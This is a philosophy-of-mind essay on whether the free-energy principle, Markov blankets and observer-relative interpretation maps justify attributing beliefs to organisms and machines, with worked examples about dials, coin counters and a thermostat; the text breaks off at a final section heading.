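The proposal is attractive because nobody has to guess at the content. Two scientists who agree on the variables, the density and the form of the belief will assign the same belief to the same internal state. But rules of this kind are easy to write. A forester could write one for tree rings and rainfall, and that would be no reason to think the tree represents rain.

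Wanja Wiese, in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, distinguishes mathematical contents from cognitive ones. A mean of −1 with a variance of 1/2 is mathematical content. It becomes a belief about moving fluid only when someone identifies the external variable with the fluid's motion. In the simulated soup, Friston made that identification himself. Wiese points out that predictive processing, as a theory of the brain, adds constraints, for example through its hierarchy of processing levels. A bare Markov blanket has no such hierarchy. Even for brains, *Moderate Predictive Processing* concludes that the framework's constraints are too weak to settle what generative models represent, and recommends that both sides moderate their claims.

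### Four notions of representation

Pezzulo and Sims think that participants in this debate start from different notions of representation, and that the choice of notion largely determines the verdict. Some focus on organization and argue that the blanket separates the inside from the outside, so the inside has to infer what it can't reach, and every organism with a blanket represents. Others ask whether internal states resemble external ones, whether they have content about the environment, or whether they can stand in for things that are absent. *E. coli* counts as representing under the first notion, but perhaps only organisms that plan do under the last.

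This explains why people who accept the same equations can disagree about representation, but the four notions aren't necessarily equally good. If having a blanket is sufficient for representation, the word "representation" can't mark a difference among systems with blankets, and most of the dispute is about that difference. Pezzulo and Sims are sympathetic to the idea that representation evolved because standing in for absent things helped some organisms survive in complex environments. They note that on this view a stone doesn't represent gravity.

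Their discussion of content also raises a doubt about resemblance. They imagine a simulated rodent that explores with its whiskers. One kind of generative model would have variables for walls and corridors. Another would only relate the rodent's movements to the touches that follow. For example, the rodent would move forward if it swept its whiskers and felt nothing. The second model can guide the rodent well without any variable that corresponds to a wall. The same may be true of a baseball fielder, who can catch a ball without modelling its trajectory by running so that its image stays still on the retina.

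### The same predictions from different states

Baltieri and colleagues (2025), in *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing*, make this doubt precise. They treat the environment and the agent's generative model as two machines with hidden states. Each machine takes actions as inputs and produces observations as outputs. Coalgebra is a branch of mathematics suited to comparing such machines by their behaviour. Two deterministic machines with given starting states are behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every sequence of inputs.

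Suppose the environment is a hidden dial with six positions, numbered 0 to 5. Pressing a button moves the dial forward one position, and a lamp lights up whenever the position is odd. The model is a dial with four positions that follows the same rules.

| Button presses | Environment's position | Model's position | Lamp, in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | on |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | off |
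| 3 | 3 | 3 | on |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | off |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | on |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | off |

The model always predicts the lamp correctly, but you can't tell the environment's position from the model's. When the model is at 0, the environment may be at 0, 2 or 4. Nor is the model a simplified copy of the environment, because merging positions of a six-position dial in a way that preserves how it turns can leave a cycle of one, two or three positions, but never four, as the model has.

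Both dials reduce to a switch that alternates between off and on, so a representationalist can still say that a good model must share the structure of what the agent can observe, even if it doesn't share the structure of the hidden causes. Gładziejewski already allows that generative models are selective and idealized, and capture only what matters for action. The example counts more against the stronger claim that a brain which predicts well must become a copy of its environment.

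Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a coin always lands heads in one hidden state and always lands tails in another, and the state is chosen at random before every toss. A model with a single state, "fair coin", matches neither hidden state, yet no model can predict the tosses better. Baltieri and colleagues therefore reject a state-by-state comparison as too strict. They also reject a comparison of Bayesian beliefs that ignores what the machines output, because it makes all machines equivalent. They prefer to compare probability distributions over hidden states, and they treat two distributions as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for observations, now and after any sequence of actions. The fair-coin model meets this definition because a fifty-fifty distribution over the two hidden states also gives heads a probability of one half.

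But this definition seems too lenient for inference. Suppose nature picks the coin's state once and never changes it. Before the first toss, the fifty-fifty distribution still gives heads a probability of one half on every future toss, so the fair-coin model still counts as equivalent. After one toss lands heads, anyone who understood this coin would expect heads every time, but the fair-coin model would stay at one half. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that their test moves beliefs forward without using new observations, and they leave learning and action to later work. The two dials are better evidence that good prediction doesn't require mirroring, because their predictions still agree however much of the lamp's history an observer has seen.

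## The enactivist case that synchrony is coupling and not representation

The four-position dial predicts the lamp without mirroring the hidden positions. Enactivists argue the converse, that one system can mirror another perfectly without representing it. They see cognition as an organism's self-maintaining engagement with its surroundings, and most of them think its basic forms need no internal representations. Their allies, the ecological psychologists, follow James Gibson's work on perception. They hold that an animal with the right skills picks up what it needs directly from a rich environment, without having to reconstruct the scene from poor sensations.

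Enactivists disagree about the free-energy principle. Some keep the mathematics and drop the talk of hypotheses and evidence. They can accept the blanket, the steady state and the synchronization map, and still deny that any of this amounts to belief. Others reject the steady state, and therefore the map, because they think the steady state leaves out what makes something an organism.

### Two clocks on a beam

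Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, want to keep the free energy principle. They argue against the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that the brain unconsciously infers the causes of the ambiguous signals it receives, much as a scientist tests hypotheses. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy built a theory of the predictive brain on this idea and concluded that the mind is "inferentially secluded" from the world.

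Bruineberg and his co-authors answer with the example of Huygens's pendulum clocks, which synchronize by nudging the beam they hang from. The clocks don't synchronize if their natural periods differ too much, if someone holds the beam still, or if the beam is too rigid or too flexible.

By the reasoning in Friston's 2013 paper, the beam is a Markov blanket with one clock inside it and the other outside. As the clocks synchronize, the state of each becomes a good predictor of the state of the other, and free energy falls. So the inside clock "infers" the state of the outside clock, which is hidden behind the beam.

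Bruineberg and colleagues think one can say this, but that it explains nothing. The periods of the clocks and the stiffness of the beam explain the synchrony, and these are properties of the whole arrangement. No component inside the blanket specifically does the inferring. On their reading, Friston uses "inference" for whatever process gives the two sides of the blanket high mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They reserve "inference" for a probabilistic relation between representational states, and doubt that clocks or the particles in Friston's primordial soup have such states.

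Mutual information is the same in both directions. In the three-number example, where the internal and external states have a correlation of one third, it is −½ ln(1 − 1/9), or about 0.06 nats. The belief construction is also symmetric there, because the internal and external states have the same average and variance given b. It therefore gives the external state as good a belief about the inside as it gives the internal state about the outside, and if that is enough for belief, the scene someone is looking at has beliefs about her visual cortex.

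The clocks fit the definition of a blanket less well than Bruineberg and colleagues suppose. They infer that the clocks are independent given the beam's movement because the clocks don't synchronize when the beam is fixed, but this shows only that the clocks influence each other through the beam. Huygens's pendulums ended up swinging in opposite directions, so their pushes on the beam nearly cancelled. An observer can learn little about either pendulum from the position of an almost motionless beam, but can tell where one pendulum is by looking at the other. The symmetry argument still holds, because the three-number example meets the definition exactly.

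Friston could accept the argument without changing his theory, since he already uses "belief" in a deflationary sense. The philosopher Andy Clark offers a more substantial reply, which Bruineberg records and tries to answer in *Anticipating Affordances* (2018), the thesis that includes the paper. Clark says that in a predictive brain, predictions flow down from stored knowledge and errors flow up. Without that knowledge, he argues, it is mysterious how the looping interaction between brain, body and world ever reduces the mismatch between them.

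Bruineberg and his co-authors reply that past learning survives as readiness to act in particular ways, which need not involve a stored description of the world. They leave open whether explaining some organisms will require representations, and they don't claim that a pair of clocks is alive in the way a cell is. The clock example therefore shows that synchrony is not sufficient for representation, but it can't show that a brain synchronizes with its surroundings in the way that clocks do.

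### From covariation to content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their position radical enactivism, gave the objection a more general form in 2013. By "content" they mean something with conditions of correctness. A state with content takes the world to be a certain way, and can therefore be right or wrong. Applied to a Markov blanket, the argument goes like this:

1. Synchrony across a blanket makes internal states covary with external states, and does nothing more.
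2. Covariation is everywhere. Tree rings covary with rainfall, and one clock covaries with another.
3. A state has content only if it can be correct or incorrect.
4. Covariation has no conditions of correctness. Two variables covary or they don't, and neither is thereby true or false of the other.
5. So synchrony across a blanket does not give internal states content.

The conclusion follows without the second premise. That premise makes the fourth harder to deny, because anyone who says that covariation is a kind of content has to accept that the tree has content.

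Kirchhoff and Robertson use similar reasoning when they object that Kiefer and Hohwy's divergence only measures covariance. Mutual information is itself such a divergence. It compares the joint distribution of two variables with the distribution they would have if they were independent. But the divergence in free energy compares an encoded belief with the posterior, and its value can be very different from the mutual information. In the three-number example, the mutual information between inside and outside is 0.06, while the encoded belief's divergence from the posterior averages 0.5. The shared formula therefore doesn't show that both measure covariation.

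A free-energy theorist will probably deny the first premise, because the encoded belief is a probability distribution and statisticians routinely score distributions against what happens. Suppose the blanket state is 2 and the internal state is at its expected value of −1. The encoded belief has a density of 0.56 at an external state of −1 and 0.21 at an external state of 0, so it scores better if the external state is −1 than if it is 0. Covariation alone can't be scored this way. But the theorist supplied the distribution along with the map, and a forester who pairs ring widths with distributions over rainfall could score the tree in the same way.

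Some theorists don't need to rebut this argument. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues use "belief" to mean just a probability density and never intended it to have content, so they disagree with the radical enactivists only about how to use the word "belief".

Representationalists such as Gładziejewski can also accept every step of the argument, because its conclusion is only that synchrony doesn't supply content. Synchronized states may still get content from somewhere else, just as a printed timetable can be wrong about the trains even though ink alone has no truth conditions.

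The usual candidate for the extra ingredient is biological function. On this view, a state's evolutionary history determines what would make it incorrect. Hutto and Myin grant that evolution can direct an organism's responses at particular things, but they don't think this amounts to content. Natural selection favours frogs that catch flies, whether the frog's brain represents them as flies, as food or as nothing. They think content arises only with social practices such as language. Their main disagreement with representationalists is over whether biological function can supply content, and the mathematics of Markov blankets has no bearing on that.

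The argument also divides enactivists. Many of them say that organisms engage in "sense-making", which means responding to things according to their significance for the organism's own survival and way of life. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) recounts Hutto and Myin's objection that this may reintroduce representational content. Kirchhoff once concluded that, if it does, a lean version of the free-energy principle is better off without sense-making. Thompson has defended the concept against the radical enactivists.

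### Inference for the control of action

Bruineberg and colleagues' second argument against the scientist metaphor starts from the purpose of free energy. Changing the internal state can bring free energy closer to the improbability of an organism's sensations, but only action can make the sensations less improbable. Hohwy describes someone sinking toward the bottom of the sea with a weight around her feet, who perceives her situation perfectly well. Bruineberg and colleagues add that she needs to cut the rope with the knife in her pocket. Similarly, a man falling down the stairs could predict every bump correctly, but his brain has to treat the fall as a highly unlikely event and get him back on his feet.

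So if the brain is a scientist, it is a "crooked and fraudulent" one, a phrase the paper credits to Friston. It starts out committed to the theory that it is alive and manipulates the experiment until the data support it. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that an organism's central question is what to do. They describe its surroundings as a landscape of affordances, the possibilities for action that an environment offers an animal with certain abilities. An apple invites eating when a person is hungry, and a ringing phone invites answering unless the person is in the middle of a conversation.

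This undermines the picture of perception as disinterested research, but a biased investigator still needs good information, and an estimate that serves action is still an estimate. The woman in the sea has to register where the rope is and whether the knife is open. Bruineberg accepts something close to this elsewhere in his thesis, where he writes that optimal regulation has to take the estimated state of the world into account because that state determines what an action will lead to.

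Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, develop the emphasis on action into what they call "enactive inference". The two densities are the encoded belief q and the generative model. In their version, the generative model mainly specifies how likely each observation is in each hidden state, how hidden states change under each action, which observations the organism prefers, and where it starts. To choose what to do, the organism first estimates the hidden state, a step other theorists call perceptual inference. It then gives higher probability to policies (sequences of actions) with lower expected free energy, and takes the next action that its beliefs about policies favour. That action changes the world, which produces a new observation, and the cycle starts again.

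Ramstead and colleagues use this to argue against representationalists who treat the generative model as a kind of map in the brain. They say that internal states encode q but nothing encodes the generative model, which an organism "entails" by behaving as the model predicts. For example, a person's generative model includes the expectation of being at about 37 °C. This expectation is self-fulfilling, since it is accurate because she controls her temperature by sweating, shivering and putting on a coat. They cite Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that a good controller must be a model of what it controls, and take it to mean that such models exist to regulate behaviour, not to depict the world.

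Ramstead and colleagues concede much to their opponents, however, by accepting that internal states encode structural similarities to the environment and that the organism exploits these to guide action. Gładziejewski requires much the same of a representation, so the dispute is largely about which density has the map-like properties. Ramstead and colleagues stress that the similarities exist only because the organism's own activity creates and maintains them. But internal states can still represent the environment under that condition, just as a map still represents the streets when a surveyor has to walk them every year to keep it up to date.

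The account of the generative model is harder to accept. The paper says the organism uses its generative model to select policies, but also that the model never exists outside the organism's dynamics. If nothing encodes the preferences or the effects of actions, it isn't clear what there is to use. The paper answers that the model determines the slopes of free energy that internal states descend. But a hillside guides a rolling ball in the same way, and such a model only summarizes what the system tends to do. This account suits a bead on a spring well enough, but it suits the simulated planners that Pezzulo and Sims describe much less well, because programmers write the transition probabilities into those agents and the agents compute with them. A representationalist could concede that the bead represents nothing and still argue that the planners have representations.

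### Idealized brains

In *The Idealized Mind*, Kirchhoff (2025), who co-wrote that paper, argues instead from how scientific models work. Ideal gases do not exist, but physicists learn a great deal from studying them. Similarly, he writes, the brain doesn't literally compute or process information, and neurons don't send messages. In his view, representation and computation may help scientists describe and predict, but they exist mainly in the imagination of the people who use them.

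According to Penguin's description of *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Kirchhoff thinks it is a mistake to approach neural representations through realism (roughly, they exist), fictionalism (they are useful fictions) or eliminativism (science should drop them). His position therefore differs from the standard one that they are unreal. But in a passage that Stephen Downes quotes, the book recommends treating talk of an inner world of contentful representations as "merely metaphorical". The book also treats probabilistic inference as an idealization, the claim Friston answered with his comparison to the moon.

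The comparison with gases doesn't establish Kirchhoff's conclusion that talk of representation is metaphorical. No real gas consists of point-like molecules that never attract one another, yet real gases do have pressure and temperature, and the ideal gas law is nearly right for thin ones. Brain states might likewise represent things in roughly the way idealized models describe. Ruling this out requires a reason to think that nothing in the brain has content, even approximately, and the radical enactivists try to give one.

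The comparison works better against the claim that the encoded belief exactly matches the posterior, since the match may be only approximate in a real brain. Even so, a brain close to the ideal would come close to encoding the posterior, in the theory's sense of "encoding".

### Organisms that produce themselves

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer think these reinterpretations miss a deeper conflict. They start from autopoiesis, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced to define life. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, continually regenerates itself, and sets itself apart from its surroundings as a unit. Friston has described his systems with Markov blankets as autopoietic because they hold together and persist. Di Paolo and colleagues point out that a crystal forming in a solution also organizes itself,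 holds together and persists, but does nothing to rebuild itself once it has formed.

They also reject the claim that a Markov blanket is a statistical version of "operational closure". A network is operationally closed if each of its processes depends on another process in the network and also supports one. In a living thing, the processes would run down without this mutual support. A cell's membrane, which is one product of such a network, helps keep the cell distinct from its surroundings. So do the defences that destroy viruses inside a bacterium, though they aren't at its edge. By contrast, the theory assumes a blanket and contains no account of how the system makes one.

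At steady state, the probability of finding the system in each state never changes. Di Paolo and colleagues' main objection is that organisms keep changing over their history in ways that alter these probabilities, as when a child goes from crawling to walking or an adult learns to drive. They trace these changes to adaptivity, an organism's capacity to respond to a trend toward trouble by changing course. On their account, the organism does this by changing the rules by which its state evolves, such as how strongly it responds to something in its environment. New rules produce new correlations, so the old steady state no longer holds.

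A modeller can treat a changing rule as another variable. For example, they can include the strengths of the connections in a child's brain among the internal states, and describe learning as movement through a larger space under fixed laws. This is a fair reply to the claim that adaptivity changes the laws, but it doesn't restore the steady state, because adults don't return to infancy and so no unchanging distribution describes a whole life.

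This matters for belief because the synchronization map comes from the steady-state density. While a child is learning to walk, her brain and surroundings have no such density, so the construction assigns her internal states no beliefs, even though most people would say that she is finding something out. The construction applies only before she starts learning and after she walks well and her statistics have settled. The theorist can then compute a new map, on which her expected internal states are again exactly right.

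Di Paolo and colleagues consider two ways around the problem. Clark, thinking of insects that undergo metamorphosis, once suggested that the whole life cycle could count as the strategy that minimizes free energy. But if a life has a single steady state, everything a person does is statistically routine, and nobody ever does anything new. Alternatively, an organism could pass through a series of temporary steady states. But the theory then doesn't explain what triggers a transition, how long it lasts or what guides the organism through it.

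Di Paolo and colleagues also discuss a defence from Wiese and Friston's 2021 paper on autopoietic intentionality, a self-producing system's directedness toward what matters to its survival. They list the paper among attempts to reconcile enactivism with representation. By their account, the defence is that the steady state is an idealization, which theorists can relax or apply only over the period that interests them. They reply that the principle then no longer applies universally. They compare it to a theory that assumes the Earth is flat, which works well over short distances but doesn't specify the distance at which it fails.

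Over an hour in a laboratory, the statistics of an adult's visual cortex may be steady enough for a synchronization map, and a neuroscientist who wants to read beliefs from it needs nothing more. But the wider claim was that anything that persists can be described as inferring its surroundings, and an organism persists even while its statistics are changing.

Newer versions of the theory may not need a steady state. Da Costa's 2023 definition of a blanket uses whole paths through time, which have probabilities even if a system never settles down. Di Paolo and colleagues allow that a version without the steady state could change their verdict. But it would still need a fixed list of variables, and they think that development also adds and removes variables.

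Di Paolo and colleagues also object, less forcefully, that the world does more to an organism than inform it. A glass of water quenches thirst, and weightlessness makes a cosmonaut's body less dense without first informing it. Water, genetic material and heat enter cells directly, which seems to rule out a blanket between inside and outside. They call this a challenge and not an incompatibility, because it depends on how one defines "internal" and "external". They are right to be cautious, because conditional independence can hold even when inside and outside influence each other directly, as the three-number example with solenoidal flow shows. A modeller could also include what crosses the membrane in the blanket states.

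The philosopher Kathryn Nave also rejects the principle as an account of life. According to New Books Network's summary of *A Drive to Survive* (2025), she places it in the tradition of cybernetics, which analyses purposive behaviour as feedback control that keeps something stable against disturbance. This analysis applies to guided missiles as well as animals, but she holds that organisms differ because they are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves through metabolism. She calls her alternative "bioenactivism".

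One of her chapters is titled "Constraint Closure as the Basis of Intentionality", according to Better Read's listing of the book. In theoretical biology, a constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme does with a reaction. Constraints are closed when they maintain one another. For example, a cell's enzymes help to build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. If this is where intentionality comes from, a bacterium's sugar receptors are directed at sugar because the bacterium needs sugar to keep rebuilding itself, receptors included. Clocks on a beam don't need each other to keep existing, however well they synchronize. This is a principled way to separate the bacterium from the clocks, but it doesn't yet give the bacterium beliefs, since Hutto and Myin would say that being directed at sugar is still not the same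 as describing it correctly or incorrectly.

Friston has conceded part of this. Di Paolo and colleagues note that in 2013 he accepted that low entropy alone doesn't distinguish an organism from a petrified stone. In his 2019 monograph he treats systems that constantly exchange matter and energy with their surroundings as an unsolved problem, because his formalism assumes that the blanket states stay well defined over a suitable period. A cell keeps replacing the molecules of its membrane, so a blanket made of particular molecules won't last as long as the cell.

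## The case that beliefs depend on an observer's interpretation

Free-energy theorists, representationalists and enactivists disagree about what makes a state a belief, but they all look for the answer in the system, its history or its surroundings. Other researchers think the answer also depends on an observer. On their view, a state counts as a belief only under an interpretation, and an observer may choose any interpretation that fits how the system changes.

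The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced this view in *Intentional Systems* (1971). *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways of predicting what something will do. An engineer can predict an alarm clock from the physics of its parts (the physical stance), and its owner can predict it by assuming that it works as designed (the design stance). Neither stance helps much against a chess computer, so a player predicts its moves by working out what a rational opponent who wanted to win would do. Dennett calls this the intentional stance and holds that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and extensively is a true believer.

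One can also predict what the lectern that Friston, Wiese and Hobson mention will do by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. Dennett excludes lecterns because everyone already knows they will stay put, so attributing beliefs to them adds no predictive power.

### A consistency test

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, share Dennett's starting point but use a mathematical test instead of a predictive one. They begin with a "machine", which is a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule (possibly involving chance) for how each input changes the state. To interpret it, an observer supplies two things. One is a model of an imagined world, with hidden states that produce the inputs. The other is an interpretation map, which assigns each state of the machine a probability distribution over the hidden states. The test then goes like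 this:

1. Take a state of the machine and look up the belief assigned to it.
2. Let an input arrive, and use Bayes' rule and the model to work out what someone with that belief should believe next.
3. Find the state the machine moves to, and look up the belief assigned to that state.
4. Check that the two beliefs are equal. This must hold for every starting state, every input that the old belief allows, and every next state that could follow.

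If the hidden state h stays fixed, the condition is

ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) / p(s | y)

Here ψ is the interpretation map, y and y′ are the machine's old and new states, and φ(s | h) is the probability of input s if the hidden state is h. The denominator is the probability of s under the old belief. This is Bayes' rule, except that the machine's own dynamics must produce the posterior.

### A machine that counts coin flips

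Virgo and his co-authors describe a machine that only counts heads and tails. After 7 heads and 3 tails it is in state (7, 3), and another head takes it to (8, 3).

Suppose an observer models the inputs as tosses of a coin that lands heads with a fixed but unknown probability h. The beta distribution, Beta(a, b), is a convenient way to represent beliefs about h. Its density is proportional to h^(a−1) (1−h)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). Bayes' rule multiplies the density by h after a head and by 1−h after a tail, so a head adds one to a and a tail adds one to b.

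Anna assigns each state the belief Beta(heads + 1, tails + 1), which treats every value of h as equally likely before the first toss. Ben assigns Beta(heads + 2, tails + 2), which starts from a mild expectation that the coin is fair. State (7, 3) is therefore the belief Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 0.667, under Anna's interpretation, and Beta(9, 5), with a mean of 0.643, under Ben's. If the next toss is a head, Bayes' rule updates these beliefs to Beta(9, 4) and Beta(10, 5), which are the beliefs Anna and Ben assign to the new state, (8, 3). Both interpretations are consistent with Bayes' rule for every state and every input.

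Some readings of the same state differ only slightly, but others differ a lot. An observer who adds 1 to the heads count and 89 to the tails count reads state (7, 3) as Beta(8, 92). On this reading, a machine that has just seen 7 heads in 10 tosses believes that heads are rare, because it started with a strong conviction that it is only beginning to give up.

Observers can also choose different hypotheses. Virgo and colleagues describe a second machine that stores only how many more heads than tails have arrived. They interpret it as deciding between two coins, one that lands heads 75 percent of the time and another that lands heads 25 percent of the time. If the odds start even, each head triples the odds on the first coin and each tail divides them by three. An observer can interpret the counting machine the same way, because its two counts determine the difference. In state (7, 3) the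 difference is 4, so the odds on the first coin are 81 to 1.

| Interpretation | Belief in state (7, 3) | Chance it gives to heads on the next toss | The same chance after one more head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 and 1 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.667 | 0.692 |
| Add 2 and 2 | Beta(9, 5) | 0.643 | 0.667 |
| Add 1 and 89 | Beta(8, 92) | 0.080 | 0.089 |
| Two possible coins | 81 to 1 on the 75 percent coin | 0.744 | 0.748 |

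The test does exclude some natural readings. Suppose an observer says that in state (7, 3) the machine is certain that h is 0.7, the fraction of heads so far. This interpretation fails because someone certain of that would stay certain after another head, but the same rule assigns (8, 3) certainty that h is 0.727.

Anyone can test whether a particular interpretation passes by measuring how the machine changes state. But no one can choose between Anna's interpretation and Ben's by measuring those changes. Virgo and colleagues leave open that something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention or its evolutionary history, could favour one of them. The counts also don't show whether the inputs are coin tosses or something else, such as red and blue cars passing a sensor.

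### Trivial interpretations and noisy machines

Every machine has at least one interpretation that passes the test. If the observer's model contains a single hypothesis, the observer assigns every state certainty in that hypothesis, and no evidence can change it. Other trivial interpretations look more substantial. For example, an observer could assign every state of a tree the belief that there is a 30 percent chance of life on Mars, using a model in which rain in the tree's forest is independent of life on Mars. When it rains, Bayes' rule keeps the belief at 30 percent, which matches the belief assigned to the tree's new state. So we learn nothing about a system from its passing the test unless the assigned beliefs vary from state to state.

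Non-trivial interpretations are much harder to get. Suppose the coin counter occasionally misses a head, so a head in state (7, 3) usually moves it to (8, 3) but sometimes leaves it at (7, 3). Both possible next states must then stand for the updated belief. The state (7, 3) would therefore have to stand for the same belief before and after the head, so Anna's and Ben's interpretations both fail. This holds even if the counter misses only one head in a million, because the test depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Virgo and colleagues show that if a finite machine can go from any state to any other under every input, all its states must stand for the same belief.

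This seriously limits the test's use on cells and brains, which are noisy. An observer can idealize the noise away, as engineers do with digital circuits. Virgo and colleagues also expect similar tests to exist for approximate inference, perhaps with free energy measuring how good the approximation is, but they don't give such a test.

### Beliefs that are consistent and wrong

The test refers only to the machine and the observer's model, so the beliefs can be wrong about the machine's actual surroundings. Suppose the coin counter's inputs alternate between heads and tails. After ten inputs it is in state (5, 5), which Anna reads as Beta(6, 6). On her reading, the machine gives the next toss an even chance of landing heads, though anyone who noticed the pattern could predict it with certainty. The machine's inference is correct under a model that assumes the tosses are independent, but that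 assumption is false here.

Representationalists found this kind of error missing from the synchronization map, and Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also find it missing from the free-energy literature. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, add that free-energy researchers tend to seek a single, privileged belief state for each system. McGregor and colleagues instead want to consider every belief an observer could consistently assign to it.

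Under the synchronization map, the real coin would settle the argument between Anna and Ben, but the machine could never have the wrong model. Interpretation maps allow wrong models, but for the same reason they allow too many of them.

Interpretation maps also don't need a steady state. The coin counter never reaches one because its counts only grow, so there is no steady-state density from which to compute a synchronization map, but an observer can still interpret it from the first toss. This partly answers Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer's objection about organisms that are still learning, since an observer wouldn't have to wait for a child's statistics to settle before attributing beliefs to the child. It doesn't answer their objection about development, because the observer still needs a fixed list of states.

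Virgo and colleagues looked in the free-energy principle for the components of their own account and found most of them. The encoded belief q has the right form to be an interpretation map, but they could not find a consistency condition that q satisfies as the system changes.

### Every good regulator has a model

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) revisit Conant and Ashby's theorem, which Ramstead and colleagues cited. They argue that the original proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. The theorem also seems to conflict with the many simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. For Conant and Ashby, a model had to behave like a simplified copy of what it models. The 2025 paper replaces the copy with an interpretation map and treats beliefs as sets of possibilities, without probabilities.

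A simple thermostat, which turns a heater on or off, shows how this works. In each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor then reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "fine" at 20, and "warm" at 21 or above. The thermostat turns the heater on after "cold", turns it off after "warm", and changes nothing after "fine".

| Heater | Temperature | Next temperature | Sensor | Next heater setting |
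|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | fine | on |
| on | 20 | 21 | warm | off |
| off | 21 | 20 | fine | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | cold | on |

The *good set* contains the combinations of thermostat state and room state that the observer counts as success. Here, it is every combination with a temperature from 19 to 21. Some of these combinations lead out of the set. For example, if the heater is on at 21 degrees, the next temperature is 22. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. The four combinations in the table form one. The thermostat is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

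The observer reads beliefs off the regulating set. In that set, the heater is on only when the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, so "on" stands for the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and "off" likewise stands for 20 or 21. These beliefs change sensibly. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20 and turned on the heat would expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then read "fine", she would conclude that it was 20. The thermostat stays on, which stands for the weaker belief "19 or 20". The definition allows this because a believer may forget information as long as she doesn't rule out anything her evidence leaves open.

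Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator of an environment exactly when an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about that environment and as believing, in every state, that its goal is met. The proof is short because the descriptions in terms of regulation and belief use the same sets. A system that never leaves the regulating set has assigned beliefs that never exclude the truth, and if the regulating set lies inside the good set, every state the agent considers possible meets its goal.

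The result is so close to a translation that it can't show the thermostat had beliefs all along in any richer sense. The observer also chooses which regulating set to use. If 18 to 22 degrees is good enough, the four combinations in the table still form a regulating set, but so does a larger set in which the heater can be on anywhere from 18 to 21. "On" then stands for either "19 or 20" or "18 to 21", depending on the observer's choice. The model also need not match the thermostat's actual room, because the proof applies to any environment the thermostat could regulate.

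The model may also be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator because it holds a door open, yet it has only one state, so its belief is always the whole regulating set. Virgo and colleagues accept that their theorem covers the doorstop, but they doubt that anyone should take the interpretation seriously. They contrast it with a detective, whose assigned beliefs narrow as she eliminates suspects. Most organisms and robots probably lie somewhere in between. On their account, creatures that succeed with no apparent model do have one, but it is simple.

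Other theorems give conditions under which a model must be more than trivial. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent which does well on average across a suitably structured family of prediction tasks must have an internal memory that distinguishes situations that call for different predictions. A doorstop succeeds because holding one door is a single, undemanding task. But even a rich model might not be enough for agency. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that regulators, including thermostats, contain models, and argues that agency also requires the right physical organisation, which it ties to metabolism.

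Virgo and colleagues compare the theorem with the free-energy principle. Their belief map comes from a set that the system never leaves, much as the synchronization map comes from a steady state, but they don't know whether the two results are precisely related. They write that the work arose partly from an attempt to strip away the approximations and technical assumptions in Friston's 2019 monograph, to understand "what it's really saying". They insist that an observer has to decide where the agent's boundary lies, what the agent is trying to do and how it does it. They suggest that biology might leave less freedom in some of these choices, for instance if the good set consists of the states in which the organism still exists.

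### Beliefs read from behaviour alone

McGregor and colleagues leave out the internal state and interpret only how a system responds to its inputs. The observer imagines an environment where a signal marks success, and checks whether the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. If so, the observer may attribute that environment to the system as its combined beliefs and goals.

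This framework is very permissive. Every system has an interpretation, because an observer can imagine an environment in which success is guaranteed whatever the system does, and any behaviour is then optimal. For a deterministic system, the observer can also imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible, so that only the actual behaviour is optimal. A stone rolling down a hill can then be interpreted as believing that it has to take exactly the path it takes. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such attributions are often useful, and they acknowledge that their framework can't rank one attribution above another.

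An agent's behaviour reflects both its beliefs and its goals. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent's first move usually succeeds, say 90 percent of the time, and takes it to room X. Otherwise the move fails and takes it to room Y. The agent can't tell the rooms apart. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. An agent that needs to succeed only once should choose B, because if it is in X, it has already succeeded. It therefore acts as if it were sure of being in Y, though Bayes' rule gives Y a probability of 10 percent. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating beliefs "value-laden filtering". They also show that the observer can just as legitimately interpret the agent as updating its beliefs by the ordinary Bayesian rule.

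Knowing the internal state as well as the actions narrows the possible interpretations a little. Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to update correctly and its actions to be optimal given its assigned beliefs and goals. Suppose the coin counter has to call each toss, and calls heads whenever heads are ahead. If its goal is to be right, this rules out the reading on which it thinks heads are rare, but that reading is still allowed in state (7, 3) if its goal is to be wrong. Anna's and Ben's readings imply the same call in every state, so no sequence of calls could distinguish them.

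### Whether observer-relative belief is belief

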